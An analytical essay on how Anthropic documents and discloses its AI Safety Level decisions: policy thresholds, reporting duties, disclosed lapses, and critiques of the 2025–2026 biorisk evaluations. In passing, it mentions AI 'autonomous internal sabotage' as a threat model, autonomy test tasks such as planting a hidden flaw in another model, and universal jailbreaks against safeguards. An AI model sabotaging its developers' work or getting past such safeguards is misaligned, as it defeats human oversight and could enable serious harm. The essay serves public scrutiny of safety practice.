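# How Anthropic Publicly Justifies Its AI Safety Level Decisions

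## What the policy requires Anthropic to write down, and who may read it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023. Its central promise is not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic harm as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. To keep the promise, Anthropic must judge how close each new model comes to having dangerous abilities.

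Anthropic makes its AI Safety Level decisions itself. Outsiders learn of them mostly from the system card, a public document released with each model that describes the tests and summarises the decision. How far outsiders can check a decision depends on what the company has promised to write down and who may read each version.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and stayed in force until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an unofficial archive copy of the October 2024 version, already has the same decision procedure in nearly the same words.

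### Safeguards and thresholds

An AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard is a set of safeguards, and higher-numbered standards require stronger protection. Anthropic modelled the scheme loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each standard includes deployment safeguards against misuse of the model and security safeguards against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of Anthropic's protections.

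ASL-2 is the baseline. Its deployment safeguards include a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse and a channel for reporting flaws. Its security safeguards should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 deployment safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. ASL-3 security has to protect the model weights against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and similar attackers, but it does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic.

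A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 has four. CBRN-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires both halves of ASL-3. CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher, and AI R&D-5 when it can speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic put at roughly a thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year.

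The CBRN-3 definition compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic says in one footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. In another, it says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and mentions a list of particular abilities that would trigger stronger measures. It treats that list as sensitive, but planned to share it with bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which test models for governments, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A member of the public who saw every test score would still not know the exact threshold Anthropic compares them with.

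Older documents use "ASL" for both safeguards and models. In 2023 Anthropic intended the term mainly for safeguards, but it also classed Claude 2 itself as ASL-2. Since October 2024 the term has covered only safeguards. A model running under ASL-3 protections therefore need not have crossed any threshold, because Anthropic may have applied the protections without establishing whether the model had crossed one.

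### What the 2023 version promised

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to publishing evaluation results after a model's deployment "where possible", either in the document released with the model or later, if delay served a broad safety interest. It promised more information to its two governing bodies, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post containing the company's own description, presents the Trust as five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who can select and remove a growing share of the Board. Anthropic was to give both bodies evaluation results promptly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, was also to write them a quarterly report on how well the company was carrying it out, including any deficiencies.

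The 2023 text gave outsiders a numerical threshold that later versions lack. A model triggered the alarm for autonomous abilities if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. Anthropic printed five sample tasks, including building a simple self-spreading program and adding a hidden flaw to another model. Anyone with the published scores could have compared them with the threshold. The text gave no equivalent figure for weapons, however, and Anthropic could set aside a triggered alarm if further analysis showed the test to be overly conservative, provided it built new tests and updated the policy before training continued.

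In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a written argument that the model is far enough from each threshold. Its reasons were that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons are sensible, but the change means that outsiders now have to assess an argument, which they cannot do without access to it.

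### From first test to decision

Under version 2.2, Anthropic starts with a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full examination. A model qualifies if effective compute has risen fourfold or if six months have passed, during which better fine-tuning and prompting will have accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a full examination at their discretion. A model that meets none of these conditions needs no further testing.

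In the full examination, or comprehensive assessment, Anthropic must make the case that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving a finished model. The case has four parts. First, Anthropic must map the threats, including who might attack, by what route, and at which steps they would get stuck without a capable model. Second, it must argue that it has left no substantial threat unexamined, which is hard to prove. Third, it must run evaluations that give strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills. Fourth, staff must explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model's weakness and not a badly built test.

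Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, is a separate requirement because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic has to assume that attackers may bypass the model's refusals or steal its weights. It therefore tests versions without the safety training that could hide an ability, and allows for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have. Finally, staff informally forecast how much scores will rise before the next round of testing. The whole process, including the decision, should ideally take about a month.

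Staff put the findings into a Capability Report, where they argue that the threshold is sufficiently far away and recommend what to do about deployment. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final determination. If they decide to deploy, they share the decision, the report, and any internal or external feedback with the Board and the Trust "before moving forward". Neither body has to approve the decision. The Board formally votes on changes to the policy, and the Trust has a right to be consulted on them.

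If Anthropic cannot make the case, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It then applies the ASL-3 safeguards, checks that the model does not need ASL-4, and writes a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections meet the standard. That report goes through the same review process and to the same two decision-makers, who must re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

So the burden of proof is on the claim that a model is far below the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a possibly long period in which it can neither show that models are close to a threshold nor rule it out. When Anthropic keeps a model at ASL-2, it is claiming that the model lacks certain abilities, and readers need to know its grounds. A move to ASL-3 may mean only that Anthropic could not show that the model lacks those abilities, so readers need to know instead whether the safeguards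 work and how far off the next threshold is.

Anthropic leaves the required strength of the argument to judgment, using the phrases "compelling case" and "strong evidence" without setting a threshold for either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the trigger had become "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The commenter added that a chief executive has every incentive to release models. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and argued that the chief executive only accepts or vetoes a case that staff have already made. The first commenter apologized and retracted both points, but maintained that an opaque internal process had replaced a measurable trigger.

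The remaining complaint is correct about outside checking. The claim that this is only a veto is a fair reading of the text, but it assumes that staff would refuse to write a favourable report on weak evidence, and version 2.2 names no one to make that decision.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's other duties add to this concentration of authority. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves training and deployment decisions, interprets the policy where its meaning is a judgment call, and receives employees' anonymous reports of violations. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the Board. Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Both are co-founders.

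### Who gets to read what

| Reader | What Anthropic owes them under version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Capability Report and Safeguards Report, on which they decide |
| Board and Trust | The decision, the underlying reports and all feedback, before deployment goes ahead; plans for any interim safeguards |
| Staff with regular clearance | Summaries of the reports, without highly sensitive information |
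| A smaller group of staff | A minimally redacted version of the reports |
| Outside experts | Requests for their input, with no stated right to a particular version; a yearly outside review of procedure |
| US government | Notice when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection |
| The public | "Key information" without sensitive details, including summaries of the reports when Anthropic deploys a model |

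The policy requires that the Board and the Trust receive the unredacted reports. It provides for redaction only in the versions for staff and the public. The glossary of version 2.2 also lists both bodies as recipients of both kinds of report. Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's running page of policy updates records a case in which the Trust received less than the full reports. But they don't record deliveries either, so an outsider can learn little about what the Trust actually received.

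The policy is vaguer about outside experts. Anthropic commits to seeking their views on the reports, generally to improve later assessments, and "likely" before the decision when the stakes are high. In 2024 it had shown its assessment methods to both AI Safety Institutes and a selection of independent experts, noting that this did not imply endorsement. The yearly third-party review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments and expressly excludes whether the outcomes were right. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a Capability Report exists and went to the right people without judging its argument.

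The public summary also depends on the model being released publicly. In a footnote, Anthropic says that if it continues training a model or deploys it only in a limited way, it will "likely instead" share evaluation details with a relevant US government entity, which is not a firm commitment. This gap in public disclosure matters most for AI R&D-4, because a model that automates Anthropic's own research could cause harm without being released to any outside customer. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the main danger at that threshold as AI systems engaging in "autonomous internal sabotage".

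### Reasons for publishing and for withholding

Anthropic says its disclosures are meant to advance public debate on regulating the most advanced AI and "to enable examination of our actions". It also hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the public account of its first use of ASL-3, gives a similar rationale and invites feedback. A summary serves examination worst, because outsiders need the evidence to examine Anthropic's actions but only a clear description of the method to debate regulation or copy the policy.

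Anthropic also promised that, where possible, its periodic updates would describe the test results it believed would show a model was no longer safe to keep under ASL-2. This would have helped an examiner more than the other promises. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote on its update page, under a heading for planned capability assessments, that more detail would come "in the near future". The page's two entries for 2025 are about edits to the policy, so an examiner had to look for such results in the system cards.

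Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with the fullest statement of what the company withholds. The published report is a redacted version of an internal Safeguards Report, so it goes beyond the summary the policy called for. The internal version has more detail on proprietary company information, matters that could help an attacker, and preliminary analyses still being refined. In its account of the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic also withheld the specific threats it had prioritized, to avoid making attempted misuse more likely.

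The security argument is strong, since a precise account of where amateur weapon-makers get stuck would help them. Commercial secrecy mainly protects the company. The exemption for preliminary analyses is the hardest to reconcile with scrutiny of the decision, because an unfinished analysis can still have influenced it. The note gives reasons for the document as a whole, without matching them to particular cuts.

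### The lapses Anthropic reported in 2024

Anthropic has published failures of its own under the policy. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reported on its first review of its compliance with the 2023 rules. Anthropic's update page lists four lapses:

- Staff finished the most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
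- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety buffer.

The late evaluations were the least important breach, though they sound like the clearest. The buffer mattered more because it was a core part of the 2023 design. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and wanted the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of real danger, so that training could not pass the danger point between tests. Without a tested buffer, nobody could tell how far a model that passed was from that point. Anthropic replied that no existing technique could predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The elicitation gap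 also made a passing result less reassuring, since weak prompting lowers scores and makes a model look further from the threshold than it is.

Someone who read only the announcement would have gotten a milder picture. Anthropic mentioned the delay, the changed tasks and the chance of eliciting "slightly better" performance there, but mentioned the buffer only on the update page. It also said on the update page that its internal Capability Report disclosed the elicitation gaps, which is some evidence that the report was candid, though the public could not read it.

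Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, since no outside body had forced it to. In most cases it responded by loosening or clarifying the rule. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity about changing tests, and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer. Elicitation was the only area where it promised to do more, by tracking the gaps systematically. It judged that every lapse had posed minimal risk, but did not name the domain without a tested buffer or say how far the missing techniques might have raised the scores.

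## How the 2025 system cards argued about biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 in February 2025, after concluding that the model was far enough from the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. Three months later it released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, having reached the same conclusion for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

Nearly all the public evidence for these judgments is about biology, and outsiders have no test results to check for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. In both rounds Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the models for nuclear and radiological risks, but it gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

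### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes tests of six snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in its development: an early version with minimal fine-tuning, two "helpful-only" versions without the safety training, two release candidates and the final model. Different snapshots did best in different domains, so Anthropic put the highest score of any snapshot into its internal Capability Report. The public card mostly gives the final model's scores. The public score on a given test may therefore be lower than the internal one, and readers cannot tell by how much.

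The Frontier Red Team, which runs the tests, wrote the first version of the Capability Report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critique. The early results were hard to interpret, so the two teams went through several more rounds of challenge and revision than usual. Anthropic then consulted outside experts on the final results. This is a better process than a single sign-off, although both teams work for Anthropic. The company published neither document, so outsiders don't know what the teams disagreed about or whether the Alignment Stress Testing team was persuaded in the end.

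The most direct evidence came from uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score with the model was about 2.1 times the score without it, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable.

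Anthropic had also decided in advance that an average score of 80% would indicate ASL-3 abilities, and it interpreted scores below 50% to mean that several key steps were wrong. The assisted groups scored between those two thresholds, and one employee scored 91%. Anthropic responded that every plan, including the best, contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. That is a good reason to doubt that the model could guide a novice through the whole process. But the participants had 12 hours, whereas the policy's definition of CBRN-3 gives the attacker up to a year, which is enough time to discover a mistake and ask the model about it.

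The other tests were less reassuring. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology exercise made up of 13 subtasks of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic would have ruled out danger if the score were below 50% and ruled it in if the score were above 80%. The model beat the human baseline on a test of virology troubleshooting. It did so well on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, that Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27. Deloitte's experts thought it still made critical errors.

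Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but in the same passage it reported "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Both statements can be true if models improve quickly, but together they show that Anthropic considered a gap sufficient even when the next model might close it. The warning was also useful because it was a public prediction that could be checked against the next release.

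### Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 compared

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeats most of these tests. The main results bearing on CBRN-3 were:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plans (uplift trial) | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Expert red teaming by Deloitte | None; experts' overall judgment | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in parts of the process |
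| Two long virology tasks | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Approaching human level on three | Human level or better on three |

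The case that Opus 4 might be dangerous is that the model passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, the expert testers were worried, and the trial result came close to the limit.

The case that Sonnet 4 was safe is harder to reconstruct. Both of its virology scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, a range that Anthropic says calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". But Anthropic had to rule the danger out, so the relevant threshold was the rule-out threshold of 50%, which Sonnet 4 exceeded on both tasks. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 4 as slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet both of Sonnet 4's virology scores are lower than the 69.7% in the earlier card. A change in the tasks or the scoring may account for this, but Anthropic does not explain it.

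Deloitte was involved in four of these seven tests, as grader, tester or author of the questions. The results are therefore less independent of one another than a list of seven suggests, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### The acquisition trial as a worked example

In the Claude 4 trial, groups of 8 to 10 people recruited through two contracting firms had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Dividing each model group's average by the control group's gives Anthropic's ratios of 2.53 and 1.70, apart from rounding differences.

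Anthropic does not define the ± figures, even in its July and September 2025 revisions of the card. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, or margins of error on the averages, either standard errors or the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals.

Suppose they are standard deviations and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 percentage points, which is 17.3% of the control average and 6.9% of the Opus 4 average. The relative error of the ratio is roughly √(0.173² + 0.069²), or 0.186. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.186), or 1.44, gives an approximate 95% range of 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4.

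| If the ± figure is | Opus 4 ratio, 95% range | Sonnet 4 ratio, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| The half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Standard errors would give even wider ranges, but they are unlikely because individual control scores would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points. Nearly everyone would have had to score close to zero or close to full marks.

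The threshold of 2.8 falls inside the range for Opus 4 under every interpretation. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because the ratio divides by that group's average, which is the smaller of the two. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been exactly 2.8. One of the group's nine members scoring about 23 percentage points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

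Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4 result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", and the arithmetic supports this. For Sonnet 4, the trial alone puts the model below the threshold with reasonable confidence if the ± figure is a standard deviation, but not if it is a confidence interval. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable", so 1.70 is more likely to be too low than too high. It planned further testing but did not expect this to change the determination.

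### What the thresholds mean

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so a literal reading would have cleared the model. Anthropic was right not to read the threshold literally with groups this small. However, it did not say how far below 2.8 a ratio had to be. No published rule sets a cutoff between the 2.1 that was low enough in February and the 2.53 that was not in May.

The grading also changed. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift at 1.53, down from 2.1. The threshold stayed at 2.8, and the drop was twice the gap between Opus 4's uplift and that threshold. The Claude 4 description doesn't mention the 80% average that Anthropic had set in advance for the earlier trial.

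Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper threshold, five times a control score of 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it. Anthropic gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the gain as a share of the assisted score, which would make the two thresholds equivalent. Anthropic describes uplift trials as typical of tests that can show a model has crossed a threshold. With a control score of 25% and a cap of 100%, this trial could at most have failed to clear a model, not shown that it had crossed the upper threshold.

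Anthropic derived the figures 2.8 and 5 from its analysis of real-world attacks, and called it conservative to apply similar figures to a written exercise. It reasoned that writing a plan doesn't require the laboratory skills, materials and persistence that a real attack does, so the trial should overstate the danger. That is plausible, but the trial could also understate it, because a score that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, while a novice's chance of success could rise tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Whether the thresholds are conservative depends on how plan scores translate into chances of success. Anthropic says in the card that it is unsure about this and relies on a probabilistic model, which the card does not include.

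Anthropic had little direct laboratory evidence. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think, and was co-sponsoring a larger study.

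Outsiders can find these faults partly because Anthropic published the numbers, and other companies published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's biological testing was the most comprehensive among the eight companies they examined.

### Stein-Perlman's criticisms

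Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety work on the website AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published test results that mostly did not support their claims of safety. He wrote that Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests without explaining most of them, and did not say which tests its decision depended on. He called the thresholds for the acquisition trial and the bioweapons knowledge questions absurd.

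The knowledge questions are an example of what he meant. The model stands in for a novice with AI help, and Anthropic would be concerned only if it matched or beat specialists with doctorates on more than 80% of the questions. But a novice who could match them on half would already have improved a great deal. High thresholds are defensible if good scores on written questions exaggerate practical ability, and they may well do so. In that case, though, a high score is weak evidence of danger, and the test is good evidence of safety only if the model scores low. The model matched or beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions, which is not a low score.

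On the second complaint, Anthropic promised in the card to pay particular attention to "the evaluations that most strongly informed our ASL determinations". It never lists these evaluations for biology, although it calls one set of AI research tests "load-bearing". It repeatedly notes that Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replied that this does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous abilities. He is right, particularly since Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, or by how much.

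He also noticed that Anthropic reused LAB-Bench with the same threshold three months after declaring the test invalid for ruling out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and did not mention the earlier verdict. The threshold requires human-level results on all four parts. Opus 4 reached that level on three but stayed below the threshold because it fell well short on the fourth, which tests the reading of scientific figures. The reuse probably changed nothing for Opus 4, which Anthropic could not clear anyway, but it added an apparent pass to the case for Sonnet 4, which needed better evidence.

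Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. His complaints matter most for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic released that model with the weaker safeguards.

### The STREAM comparison

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) made a more systematic check, comparing the Claude 4 card with OpenAI's report on o3 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of its three authors work at GovAI, a research organisation. The paper used the reporting standard from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose authors consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, not all of which apply to every test. They cover matters such as how a test relates to a threat, who graded it, how testers drew out the model's ability and how people performed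 on it.

For most tests, two of the researchers separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle differences, by majority vote in a few cases. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered the objections. They put the details of any disagreements in a separate spreadsheet. The paper itself includes no comments from Anthropic.

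The best-reported Opus 4 test was LAB-Bench, which Anthropic had already declared saturated. It at least partially met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for the best-reported o3 test and 5 of 19 for the best-reported Gemini 2.5 Pro test. These counts measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, and Reed and colleagues say that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their marks. The comparison also left out uplift trials and red teaming, whose results were two of the main reasons for concern about Opus 4, because the standard does not yet cover them.

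None of the three companies said specifically what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues credited Anthropic with publishing thresholds for individual tests, but wanted to know how the results would combine. They asked for an indicative set of results, published in advance, that would signal higher risk, rather than a rigid formula. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic might have written that an uplift ratio above 2.8, a report from expert testers of a serious increase in risk, or a virology score above 80% would be such a signal. Readers could then have seen whether two scores in the middle zone were meant to affect the conclusion.

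No company printed a sample question either. Anthropic has two good reasons to withhold questions. They might help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues answer that a single example carries little risk of spoiling the test, and that a company can black out details such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI has done. If even that is too risky, STREAM gives credit when an outside party sees the material and vouches for it publicly. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners, which meets the first half of that condition. Neither reason for withholding questions justifies leaving out what a ± sign means or the range of a score.

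### Changes in the 2026 cards

Later cards improved on some of this. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic grouped its automated biology tests by threat, so readers can at least see which conclusion each test is meant to inform. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, much as CBRN-3 did, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic has also become more open about its doubts. In June 2026, it called its finding that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In its card for Mythos 5.1, it held the same view "with some uncertainty".

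It remains hard to check how Anthropic reaches a verdict from the evidence. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the finding depends heavily on the subjective judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. Anthropic allowed the model a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants worked for two to three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers asked Anthropic to justify the token limit or show how the score changed with a larger one.

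Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help with known weapons, and no longer argues that they are safe because they lack this ability. Stein-Perlman (2025) described this shift across the industry in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published in August 2025: once a company cannot rule out the dangerous ability, its claim of safety depends on whether its protections work.

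## The precautionary ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released by relying on safeguards rather than arguing that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Anthropic launched it under the ASL-3 Standard on 22 May 2025. In the announcement, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold.

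### Reasons for acting early

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it warned that its next model might need ASL-3. In the activation report, Anthropic says it decided shortly afterward to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3, even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were required and to start finding and fixing their faults early.

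The test results strengthened the case for precaution. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic added that determining a model's safety level takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Precaution therefore had a commercial benefit, because Anthropic could release the model before finishing that determination.

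Anthropic's early preparation for ASL-3 was voluntary, but version 2.2 of the policy made ASL-3 compulsory once the company concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3. The announcement nonetheless presents ASL-3 as something the policy "allows".

Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was less guarded in an interview with TIME than Anthropic was in its announcement. He said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) quotes the interview in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

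### What Anthropic no longer had to prove

Because Anthropic assumed that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, it did not have to prove publicly whether the model had. It had to prove only that its safeguards sufficed and that the model did not need ASL-4. This is a good tradeoff for safety, since a wrong assumption means some extra computing and some blocked questions from legitimate users. But readers learn less about the model. Ho and Berg asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Anthropic needed only enough evidence to leave the matter in doubt, and an uplift trial result close to the limit was sufficient.

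Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 but set no deadline and did not describe what evidence would settle the matter. It did not report a conclusion about Opus 4 and CBRN-3 in any entry up to August 2026 on its running page of policy updates. Newer models have since made the question less pressing. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the threshold for help with known weapons, but this doesn't show whether Opus 4 had reached it in 2025.

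### The case that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4

Anthropic defines CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state programmes, as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The system card has three biology tests for this level:

| Test | Anthropic's standard | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | No clear threshold; a score on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence of safety | 0.45 ± 0.08, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
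| Six computational biology tasks | A lower and an upper bound for each task | Clearly below the lower bound on four |
| Two days of red teaming by one expert | The expert's overall judgment | Some help in at least one place; about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of the creative biology test. Every model had already beaten the score of about 10% that the test's designers expected from human experts, and nobody knew what score would be worrying. Anthropic also warned that comparing each model with the one before can hide a gradual crossing of the threshold. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised Opus 4's score to 0.81, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That reasoning fits a novice better than the trained biologists in the CBRN-4 definition, who could check some of the answers.

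On one of the two remaining computational tasks, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs scored above the lower bound. Anthropic found that models could sometimes score well by looking up published results, which the test was not meant to measure. Scores obtained this way would overstate the danger, but a test whose answers can be looked up is poor evidence of either danger or safety.

Anthropic said it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4 capabilities, while calling its work on the threat models for that level "still preliminary". The evidence supports the narrower claim that Opus 4 was not much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at CBRN-related work. It is less clear how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet was from the CBRN-4 threshold, because Anthropic released it before adding that threshold to the policy.

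Anthropic had a stronger case for ruling out the AI research thresholds. It had committed in advance to treating any score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks as ruling out AI R&D-4, and Opus 4 scored 0.355. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.440, and Anthropic suspected that the prompts were tuned too closely to that older model, but Opus 4 was still well below the threshold. None of the four staff researchers who tried Opus 4 thought it could replace a junior colleague. Anthropic had also set a limit of a threefold median increase in these researchers' productivity, but the system card doesn't report the median. AI R&D-5, the research threshold that requires ASL-4 security, is much higher than AI R&D-4, so ruling out AI R&D-4 also rules out AI R&D-5.

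### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

The ASL-3 deployment standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. In the public Safeguards Report, Anthropic argues that no one can yet reliably quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons, so it cannot set a precise target. It instead adopted a "largely qualitative" reading, which meant identifying the most likely routes by which AI could help someone make and use such a weapon and putting "significant obstacles" along them.

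Anthropic worried most about a publicly known universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's protections on most questions in a field. It expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once is much less useful than one that keeps working. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it says the standard's purpose is to change that.

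Anthropic acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm, including unlikely ones, or complete prevention of the identified threats. It replies that the policy requires neither. The policy provides for monitoring and rapid repair because attackers are expected to get through sometimes, and it commits Anthropic to "proportional" and "iterative" measures. Anthropic adds that the drawbacks of extremely restrictive safeguards could outweigh their benefits, and that such safeguards could draw effort away from other safety work.

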